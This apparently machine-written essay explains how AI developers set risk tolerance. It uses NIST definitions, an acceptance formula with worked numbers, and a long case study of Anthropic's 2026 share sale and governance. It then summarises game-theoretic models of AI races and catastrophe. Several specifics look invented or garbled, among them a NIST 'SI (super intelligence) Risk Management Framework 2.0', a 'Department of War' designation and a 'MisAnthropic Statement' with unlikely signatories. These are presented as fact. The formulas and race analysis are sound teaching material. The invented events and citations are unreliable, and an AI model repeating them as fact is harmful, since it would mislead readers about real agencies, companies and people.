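# Risk tolerance in AI organisations: why firms accept different risks and how each settles its own trade-offs

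## What risk tolerance means in an AI organisation

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation is willing to accept to reach its objectives. Every company that builds or uses artificial intelligence has one, even if nobody has written it down. A bank that lets a language model draft letters to customers accepts that some letters will contain mistakes. A laboratory that releases a model with strong skills in biology or computer security accepts some chance that someone will use it to hurt people. Companies that face similar hazards accept very different amounts of risk, and outsiders can easily misjudge why.

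Developers train AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Deployers use somebody else's model in their own work or products, as a hospital, a law firm or an online shop might. A large company can be both.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. *Framing Risk* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out the terms, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Those consequences can be good or bad, but when only harmful events are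 considered, risk combines the probability of the harm with its size. The harm can fall outside the company, and NIST lists individuals, communities, society and the planet among those that could be affected.

Risk tolerance is narrower than risk appetite, though people often use the terms interchangeably. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite* defines appetite as the types and amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation will accept in its pursuit of value. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) illustrates the difference with an email service. Top management might state its appetite by asking that email be available for the large majority of the day. The matching tolerance is that no interruption may last longer than five minutes during core hours, which a technician can check. (An older NIST publication uses "risk tolerance" for both ideas.)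 For an AI developer, an appetite might be "we accept some misuse in order to offer wide access", and a tolerance might cap how often the model gives dangerous help under a fixed set of attacks. The written thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are attempts to state tolerances.

Risk tolerance properly applies to residual risk, which is the risk that remains after an organisation's efforts to address it. A developer that puts a dangerous model behind strong protections may bear less risk than one that releases a weaker model with none, so a model's power alone is a poor guide to its developer's tolerance.

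A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as testing, filtering, monitoring, access limits or delay. NIST's nearest term, "risk treatment", is broader. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an early sketch of the framework, lists avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring and accepting a risk as possible responses. Sharing and transferring don't count as safeguards here, because an insurance policy or a contract clause changes who pays for the harm and may leave its probability unchanged.

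### A standard without a number

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework can help an organisation rank its risks, but it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", that is, how much risk to accept. The acceptable level depends on the application, the setting, the law and industry norms, and NIST expects it to shift as these change. Organisations differ, according to NIST, because they have different priorities and resources. Where no established guideline exists, NIST says an organisation should define a "reasonable" tolerance for itself.

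This restraint makes sense for a voluntary document that has to serve both hospitals and games studios. But a company can follow the framework carefully and still accept a great deal of risk, because the result depends almost entirely on what the company considers reasonable. NIST does set one outer limit, which applies regardless of expected profit. Where severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. But NIST attaches no figure to "catastrophic" or "sufficiently", so the company still judges for itself whether it has reached the limit. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the problem of specifying a tolerance remains unsolved. That seems to describe frontier developers, since they have little history from which to estimate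 their worst outcomes.

On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft of the revision it had announced, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). NIST's diagram of the framework shows the same four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that the agency proposed in 2021. Version 1.0 remains the finished text during the comment period.

### What developers and deployers each fail to see

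NIST's *Appendix A* lists the tasks in an AI system's life. Development covers building, training and testing the model. Deployment covers piloting the system, checking that it works with older software, complying with regulations and managing the change inside the organisation. This division leaves gaps in what each side knows. NIST observes that developers often have no information about how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered.

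Suppose a model gives a wrong answer once in 500 questions. Its developer may reasonably consider that excellent for general conversation. A pharmacy that wants to use the model to check doses may reasonably find the same error rate too high, because each error could do far more harm. NIST warns that an outside supplier's risk tolerance may not align with that of the organisation that deploys its technology.

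### The acceptance rule

Risk managers often multiply the likelihood of an event by its impact, and NIST calls the product the risk's exposure. Exposure is useful for ranking risks. To decide whether to go ahead, a company must also set the exposure against what it hopes to gain, and it will care about who pays if things go wrong. A simple rule captures this. Let *V* be the company's gain from going ahead, *p* the probability of harm, *L* the size of the harm in money, and *s* the share of the harm that the company itself would bear, between 0 and 1. A company that counts only its own losses goes ahead when

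*V* > *s* × *p* × *L*

Suppose a developer expects to gain $100 million from releasing a model. It estimates a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident that would cause $10 billion in damage, and it expects to pay a quarter of that damage. Its expected cost is 0.25 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $50 million, which is less than its expected gain, so it releases the model. The total expected harm is $200 million, of which $150 million falls on other people. Unless other people also gain at least $100 million from the release, the world as a whole has a net expected loss, even though the company expects to profit.

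Rearranging the rule gives the highest probability of harm that the company will accept, *V* / (*s* × *L*), which is 4 per cent in the example. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the figure would drop to 1 per cent, even if its character and its opinion of the model stayed the same.

### Why two companies act differently on the same model

Suppose a second company has the same model and could gain the same $100 million from it, but decides not to release it. The company may think the accident is more likely or would do more damage. It may agree about the danger but expect to pay a larger share of the damage because of its contracts, its insurance or the law where it operates. Or it may agree about the danger and expect to pay the same share, but be less willing to bear the risk. Companies may also expect different gains, though this example assumes they are equal.

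Strictly speaking, only this last kind of unwillingness is a difference in risk tolerance. The rule doesn't account for it, because it treats a dollar of expected loss as equal to a dollar of gain. Multiplying the right-hand side by a caution factor *k* fixes this. A company with *k* = 1 follows the original rule, while a company with *k* = 4 wants at least four dollars of gain for every dollar of expected loss.

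| Company | *p* | *s* | *k* | Loss it weighs against $100 million | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer above | 2% | 0.25 | 1 | $50 million | Release |
| Sees more danger | 8% | 0.25 | 1 | $200 million | Hold back |
| Bears more of the harm | 2% | 1 | 1 | $200 million | Hold back |
| Is less willing to bear risk | 2% | 0.25 | 4 | $200 million | Hold back |

Anyone who sees only the decision cannot tell the three companies that hold back apart. A release or a refusal shows only whether the product of *k*, *s*, *p* and *L* is below or above *V*, and a fourfold change in any one factor has the same effect on the product. Outsiders usually have to guess *V* too.

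Company statements are weak evidence of which factor drove a release. "We judged the risk to be low" is the respectable explanation in every case, and hardly any company will announce that it went ahead because others would pay for the damage. The factors can also influence one another. A company that expects to pay little has little reason to spend money on assessing the danger, so a small *s* may lead to a low estimate of *p* that everyone at the company sincerely believes. Ordinary usage also blurs the distinction between risk tolerance and the other factors. NIST treats legal requirements as an influence on risk tolerance, whereas in the rule a stricter liability law raises *s* and can leave the company's willingness to bear risk unchanged.

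The confusion matters because the remedies differ. Better testing can bring two estimates of *p* closer together, and liability or compulsory insurance raises *s*. Neither does much to deter a board that knows the odds, expects to pay in full and still wants to take the risk. An observer cannot tell these cases apart from the decision alone and needs other evidence, such as a published estimate of the danger, the terms of an insurance policy, or a change in the law that shifts *s* while the model stays the same.

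### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that *p* is known, but for most serious AI harms nobody knows it. NIST lists some of the obstacles: experts have not agreed on reliable measurements, people can game the existing ones, laboratory results may not hold in real use, and a risk that is latent early on may grow as the system changes. NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is high or low.

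A company that is unsure which of several values of *p* is right can put their average into the rule, but the rule compares only releasing the model now with never releasing it, which leaves out the option of testing first. Suppose a company would bear all of the $10 billion harm and thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 per cent or 5 per cent. The average is 2.6 per cent, so the expected loss is $260 million and the company should refuse its $100 million gain. Now suppose a $10 million test would show which value is right. Half the time, the company would learn that the danger is small, release the model and come out $80 million ahead after the expected loss. Otherwise it would hold the model back. On average the test would earn $40 million and cost $10 million, which is better than refusing outright.

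Some losses also cannot be compensated. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected cost of $1 million. A large company can pay $10 million and carry on, but no company can pay $1 trillion, and if the loss consists of deaths, payment would not undo it. In 2021, NIST asked for an emphasis on the aggregate risk from low-probability, high-consequence AI effects. Aggregate risk matters because companies take risks repeatedly. A developer that accepts a 2 per cent chance of disaster at each release has about an even chance of at least one disaster after 35 releases, if the chances are independent.

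A company also has duties to other people. When *s* is 0.25, the company's calculation leaves out three quarters of the expected harm, which falls on people who may never have used the system or agreed to the risk. A conscientious company could choose to count their losses as its own by setting *s* to 1. That would account for the size of the harm, but not for the view that some risks are simply wrong to impose on people. A duty not to impose them works as a prohibition, which no value of *V* can outweigh.

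### Four goals in one company

Managers in a company seldom face the decision as a single comparison. They want safety (low residual risk), performance (how well the model does the work customers pay for), speed (in both releasing the product and responding to users), and low use of computing, staff and money. In the rule, performance and speed mostly raise *V*, using more resources lowers it, and safety work lowers *p* or *L*.

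A company that counts only its own losses gains from a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than *s* times the reduction in expected harm. Suppose monitoring would cut the chance of the $10 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, at a cost of $40 million. That would reduce expected harm by $100 million. A company that bears all the harm would buy the monitoring. A company that bears a quarter of it would save only $25 million and so would not, even though the monitoring costs less than half the expected harm it prevents.

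The goals also conflict in more technical ways. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, reliability, privacy and fairness, and warns that improving one can damage another. An organisation may have to choose between a more accurate model and one that people can interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST says the choice depends on the values at stake.

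Speed is not among the seven characteristics, and NIST brings in cost only for the decision to deploy, which should weigh risks and impacts against costs and benefits. In a business, speed and cost affect every choice. AI risks also compete with the company's other risks for the same budget. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin on draft guidance for executives, lists super intelligence with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains among the risks they must divide resources between. Delay is perhaps the most awkward safeguard, because another month of testing may find a dangerous fault but also costs a month of revenue, or much more if a rival releases first.

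## Why mission, money and liability lead firms to accept different risks

Companies that face the same hazard put different numbers into the acceptance rule. Mission and the need for revenue change *V*, the gain a company sees in going ahead. Wealth, reputation and the law change how much of the harm it expects to bear. The caution factor *k* depends on who is in charge and, as research on managers suggests, on what they are worried about at the time. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its risks to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

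### Mission changes what a company counts

People usually expect a company with a public mission to be more careful, and it may be, since it has reason to count losses that fall on others. But it also has reason to count other people's gains. Let *m* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a company gives to everyone else's interests, and let *G* be everyone else's gain from a release. The company goes ahead when

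*V* + *m* × *G* > (*s* + *m* × (1 − *s*)) × *p* × *L*

With *m* = 0 this is the original rule. Suppose a release would earn $100 million and carries an 8 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident, of which the company would pay a quarter. A company that cares only about profit expects to pay $200 million, so it declines. A company with *m* = 1 counts the whole expected harm of $800 million. But if it also believes that the release will bring other people $1 billion in benefits, it weighs a total gain of $1.1 billion against that harm and takes the risk that the profit-seeking company refused. If it had put the benefits at $500 million, it would have declined too, so the decision depends on an estimate of *G* that no auditor can check.

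AI developers tend to estimate *G* generously. Anthropic told investors that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley to the Associated Press as a bubble of people who sincerely think their work is for the good of humanity (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

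Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission stated in its charter alongside the owners' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, the directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The 2021 version of the charter referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). A director could not determine from either wording whether to release a particular model.

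The legal duty is also hard to enforce. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets only stockholders with large enough holdings sue over how directors balance competing interests, so people hurt in an accident could not use this duty against the company. Public benefit status mainly permits directors to consider more than money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Directors of an ordinary company who distrusted Musk would still have had to accept such a high offer, he said, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things.

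### Revenue, investors and the price of waiting

Delay costs a company more when it has large bills to pay. Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice and took $2 billion in charges for matching donations. It has signed leases and purchase commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can only meet those commitments by growing, and much of its growth depends on new models.

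Anthropic has plenty of cash, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI newsletter writer's close reading of the original filing, puts its cash at $131 billion out of $141 billion raised. Delaying a new model also leaves the existing ones on sale, so the company loses only the growth that the new one would have brought. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a new model would raise quarterly revenue by half that amount, postponing it by six weeks would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, which is far more than most safeguards cost to build.

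Investors can push a firm towards more risk or less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some would discount the stock because of the company's public-benefit duties. But according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*, Mark Levine, New York City's chief financial officer, urged Anthropic to postpone the share sale until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Pension funds have a financial reason to want caution, because a fund that owns a slice of the whole economy would bear part of the losses from a catastrophe through its other holdings, even if the AI company itself paid nothing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever.

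### Reputation and other businesses

An accident can cost a company more than the damages a court would award. Anthropic tells investors that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulatory action and drive customers away, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Google and Meta have more to lose, because a scandal over a model could also hurt their advertising businesses, which don't depend on it. A scandal that took 1 per cent off the value of a $2 trillion company would cost its owners $20 billion, twice the damage in the example above. So a large company may act as though *s* were greater than 1.

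This only works for harm that the public can trace. If a model gave a little help to each of several criminals, the company might never hear about it.

Caution can damage a company's standing too. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the courts had so far split over the designation. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the case ended.

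### A company that cannot pay

The share of the harm that a company bears also depends on how much it owns. Suppose a release would earn $6 million but carries a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, and the law makes the company pay for all the damage it causes. The expected harm is $10 million. A company with more than $10 billion expects to pay that full amount, so it declines. A company with $1 billion would go bankrupt after paying for a tenth of the damage, so it expects to lose only $1 million and accepts. Any company with less than $6 billion would also accept, though its managers could be as decent and cautious as those of the richer company.

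The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses firms that are judgment-proof, meaning that they own too little to pay what a court could order. The paper shows that such a firm has too little reason to avoid dangerous activities or to take care when it carries them out. The firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay.

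The type of liability can determine whether a firm buys a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the accident and so cut expected harm by $5 million. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the damage however careful it was. The $1 billion company would save only $500,000 by using the safeguard, so it would not buy one that cost $800,000. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the care the law requires pays nothing for the damage. If the law required this safeguard, buying it would remove the company's whole expected payment of $1 million, so the company would buy it at $800,000. If the safeguard cost $2 million, the company would not buy it under either rule, although it would still prevent $5 million of expected harm.

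With $131 billion in cash, Anthropic could pay for a $10 billion accident, which few start-ups could do. On this reasoning, the success of the leading developers should have made them more careful about harms of that size. It does little to make them more careful about the largest harms, for which every developer is judgment-proof. Anthropic warns in its filing, Nolan reported, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Owners have a reason to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone, since they would die too. But their own lives are a minute part of the loss, and no court would be left to make them pay for the rest.

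Liability constrains a company more when victims can identify the product that harmed them and the company can afford to pay damages. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Targets and survival

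So far *k* has been a fixed trait. James March and Zur Shapira gave reasons to doubt that in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), which compared decision theory with what managers had told researchers in interviews and surveys. Managers thought of risk mostly as the size of a possible loss and had little interest in reducing risk to a single number. Their willingness to take risks also changed with their circumstances. Managers whose results were below target looked for risky ways to catch up, while those safely above it avoided anything that might put them back below it. When they thought about the firm's survival, they generally became cautious. A firm can be behind its target and in danger of failing at the same time, and the risks it takes then depend largely on which of these its managers are thinking about.

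A catastrophic accident could end an AI company, and so could falling too far behind its rivals. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. A board that believes this may see moving fast as the cautious option.

Anthropic's behaviour in autumn 2026 loosely fits the theory. In September, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down, the company considered launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). It felt behind at the time. On 30 November, after its share sale had raised a record sum and given it the money to wait, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks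 to strengthen its safeguards. But two events prove little, and the later model may simply have been more dangerous.

### Who owns and controls the developers

If managers' attention matters, so does who they answer to. Anthropic has an unusually elaborate arrangement, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a single share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The seven founders hold another share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on almost everything else. That share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public investors split the other 49.9 per cent, and Anthropic tells them that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google hold shares with almost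 no voting rights.

The trustees include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a large health charity. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

| Developer | Legal form | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The founders hold 50.1% of general votes; the Trust elects most directors |
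| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026; gave up its own public-benefit status by 2024 | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
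| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang Wenfeng, who founded both |

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors may weigh its mission against stockholders' interests. Axios thinks Anthropic's public-benefit status matters more than OpenAI's foundation, but this difference makes that doubtful where safety is concerned.

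Outside shareholders have limited power over most of these companies. At five of the six, one person or a few founders can outvote everyone else on most matters, so the decision to sacrifice profit for safety is largely theirs, though they have their own money at stake. Each Anthropic founder holds about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4 per cent of the company, worth some $21 billion at the valuation of the share sale, although each has pledged to give away 80 per cent. Concentrated control also removes a check on a founder who likes risk. DeepSeek developed with little need to please outside investors, and the Future of Life Institute found that it had published no safety framework.

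### Whether mission predicts conduct

Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Most of the evidence companies offer fails that test, because statements of concern require almost no sacrifice. Anthropic has made at least two decisions that did require sacrifice. It gave up a Pentagon contract rather than accept unrestricted use of its models. It also delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

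Neither decision is a clean test. The Pentagon refusal was narrow. When reporters later asked Amodei about a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The delay concerned protections against unauthorised hacking, which a company with large customers might want for purely commercial reasons. Some caution is also good marketing for a company that sells itself as careful. A better test would be a case where a company gave up a great deal to be cautious and nobody outside noticed, but outsiders would never hear of such a case.

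Some evidence suggests that a firm's mission does not always limit the risks it takes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Staff who joined for the mission can punish a firm for neglecting it by leaving, but Coxon's departure suggests that this threat had not changed enough to satisfy him.

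A firm's legal form seems to predict very little about the risks it accepts. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, but gave a C to both OpenAI, which has a public-benefit charter, and Google DeepMind, which has none. The founders' beliefs may predict more. Anthropic's leaders have shown that they will give up some revenue for some principles, but nobody has yet seen what they would do if caution meant losing their place at the frontier.

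### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before the share sale, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

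The charge against Anthropic is strongest when it starts from what the company's leaders believe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic's business plan nevertheless depends on the technology that worries it most, and in its November amendment the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Anthropic therefore can't plead an honest mistake, as a company that thought the danger was tiny could. If it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives, worrying about the gamble doesn't excuse it. Anthropic would impose the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it and whom no insurer could compensate, while seven founders hold most of the votes. Its reputation for caution makes matters worse by attracting money and talented researchers that help it go faster.

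Parts of the statement are weaker. It gives no details of the self-serving lobbying, and its signatories disagree about what should happen instead. Some want to halt frontier development altogether, while Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of accelerating it. Some signatories have worked for or founded rival companies, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. But pointing out that other developers are worse does not answer the statement, because the signatories deny that Anthropic is safe without addressing whether it is the safest. David Krueger, who sat on the panel that gave Anthropic the top grade, therefore did not contradict himself by signing.

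### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what all developers do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

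The rule should therefore use the change in risk that a firm's participation causes, rather than the total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 per cent if Anthropic stayed out and 9 per cent if it took part, because its research and example made other companies safer. Anthropic would then be helping to build something with a 9 per cent chance of disaster, but its participation would still make the world safer. If its presence made rivals hurry, however, the chance might rise to 11 per cent, and by the same reasoning Anthropic should stop.

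The argument is coherent and could be right, but its weakness is that any developer that considers itself more careful than another can use it. Each may sincerely believe that it adds little danger, or even removes some, while together they create a great deal. Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its August 2026 risk report has a section on the benefits of operating at the frontier, according to the contents list in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Those benefits depend heavily on how rivals respond to Anthropic, and a company that wants to build has a strong incentive to assume that those rivals will respond well.

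## How competition changes the risk a firm accepts

Anthropic's case for building at the frontier depends on how its rivals respond. Researchers have studied such responses since at least 2013, first with mathematical models of a race between developers and later with experiments. The acceptance rule compares going ahead with doing nothing. A company in a race has to compare going ahead with letting a rival go first, and a risk that looks foolish in the first comparison can look sensible in the second. (Some developers' policies make their limits depend on what competitors do for this reason.)

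### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). This *s* is not the share of harm in the acceptance rule. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

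*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model in which each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A team's expected payoff is its own safety level, *s*, if it wins, and (1 − *e*) times the winner's safety level if it loses.

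In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing by hurrying, so all the danger comes from competition.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Armstrong and colleagues give the result with little algebra, but it takes only a few steps. If the leader chooses safety *s*₁, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s*₁ − Δ. Overtaking would then be worth almost *s*₁ − Δ to the follower, and staying behind would be worth (1 − *e*) × *s*₁. So the follower overtakes if

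*s*₁ − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*₁

which simplifies to *s*₁ > Δ / *e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ / *e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would be worth slightly less than 0.2. Staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. (The follower could push the leader below 0.4 by threatening to take even fewer precautions, but if the leader ignored the threat, the follower would win a race it would rather lose.)

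The follower never wins, but its presence determines how much risk the leader takes. The chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent if the lead shrank to 0.05 and fall to zero if it grew to 0.5. An observer who saw only the leader's choice might call the leader reckless in the first case and responsible in the second, although its preferences were the same in both.

### Hostility, numbers and information

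In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
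| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk here, as they do in most versions of the model, and less hostility between teams lowers it. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the 42 per cent in the table would fall to 23 per cent.

Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a leader that doesn't know a rival is close behind can't respond by dropping its precautions. Taken alone, this result favours secrecy, but the model leaves out a benefit of sharing information. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't use what it learns about a rival to check whether that rival is keeping a promise.

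### Cheaper computing can help or hurt

Computing makes up nearly all of Anthropic's spending commitments, so the price of computing could affect how much safety a developer buys. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a firm's chance of winning the race equals its share of the industry's total performance, and every firm loses something if a disaster occurs.

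The effect of the price of computing on safety depends on three numbers. The first, α, measures how quickly safety improves with the computing devoted to it, and β does the same for performance. The third, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If a firm multiplies the computing it devotes to both safety and performance by some factor, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by that factor to the power α − θβ. Cheaper computing makes identical competitors safer when α is larger than θβ and more dangerous when α is smaller.

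Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a firm has odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. The price of computing then falls, and the firm buys four times as much for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its odds improve to about 13 to 1. If θ is 2, they drop to 4.5 to 1, because the gain in performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work increases it. Jensen and colleagues also let firms change how they divide their computing between the two, and found the same dividing line between better and worse odds. They checked this by computer for many values but did not prove it.

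They also looked at what happens when only one firm gets cheaper computing. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because the favoured firm gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy can make the race more dangerous, even if it goes to the firm that fears a disaster most. Its less careful rival neglects safety to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to offset the added risk. This weakens the argument that a careful developer improves safety by competing at the frontier, since a small lead for that developer could make its rivals less careful.

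### Whether the fear of disaster slows anyone down

Self-interest may not stop a race, even when a catastrophe would ruin every competitor. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe is the same in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. The players race as if the risk were absent, however large it is.

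Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms that care only about profits continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's system gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced, and by 10 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. If racing brought a constant risk of disaster, pacing would be worth more to both firms once that risk exceeded 10 per cent a year, but they might still race. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be stable, so a firm may race simply because it expects its rival to. When it is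 high, only pacing is stable, because a firm that gets ahead can reduce the danger to itself by pausing. The cancelling argument excludes this possibility because it assumes the catastrophe is equally bad for a firm whatever it does.

Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can break an understanding to go slowly and build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Racing to the Precipice* found that knowledge of rivals made the race more dangerous, but its teams could not react to one another over time. Real developers can, so the case for openness seems stronger, at least where they have some hope of restraint.

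### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Competing firms may hurry because each wants to win, or because each ignores the losses it could cause the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing to use for making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

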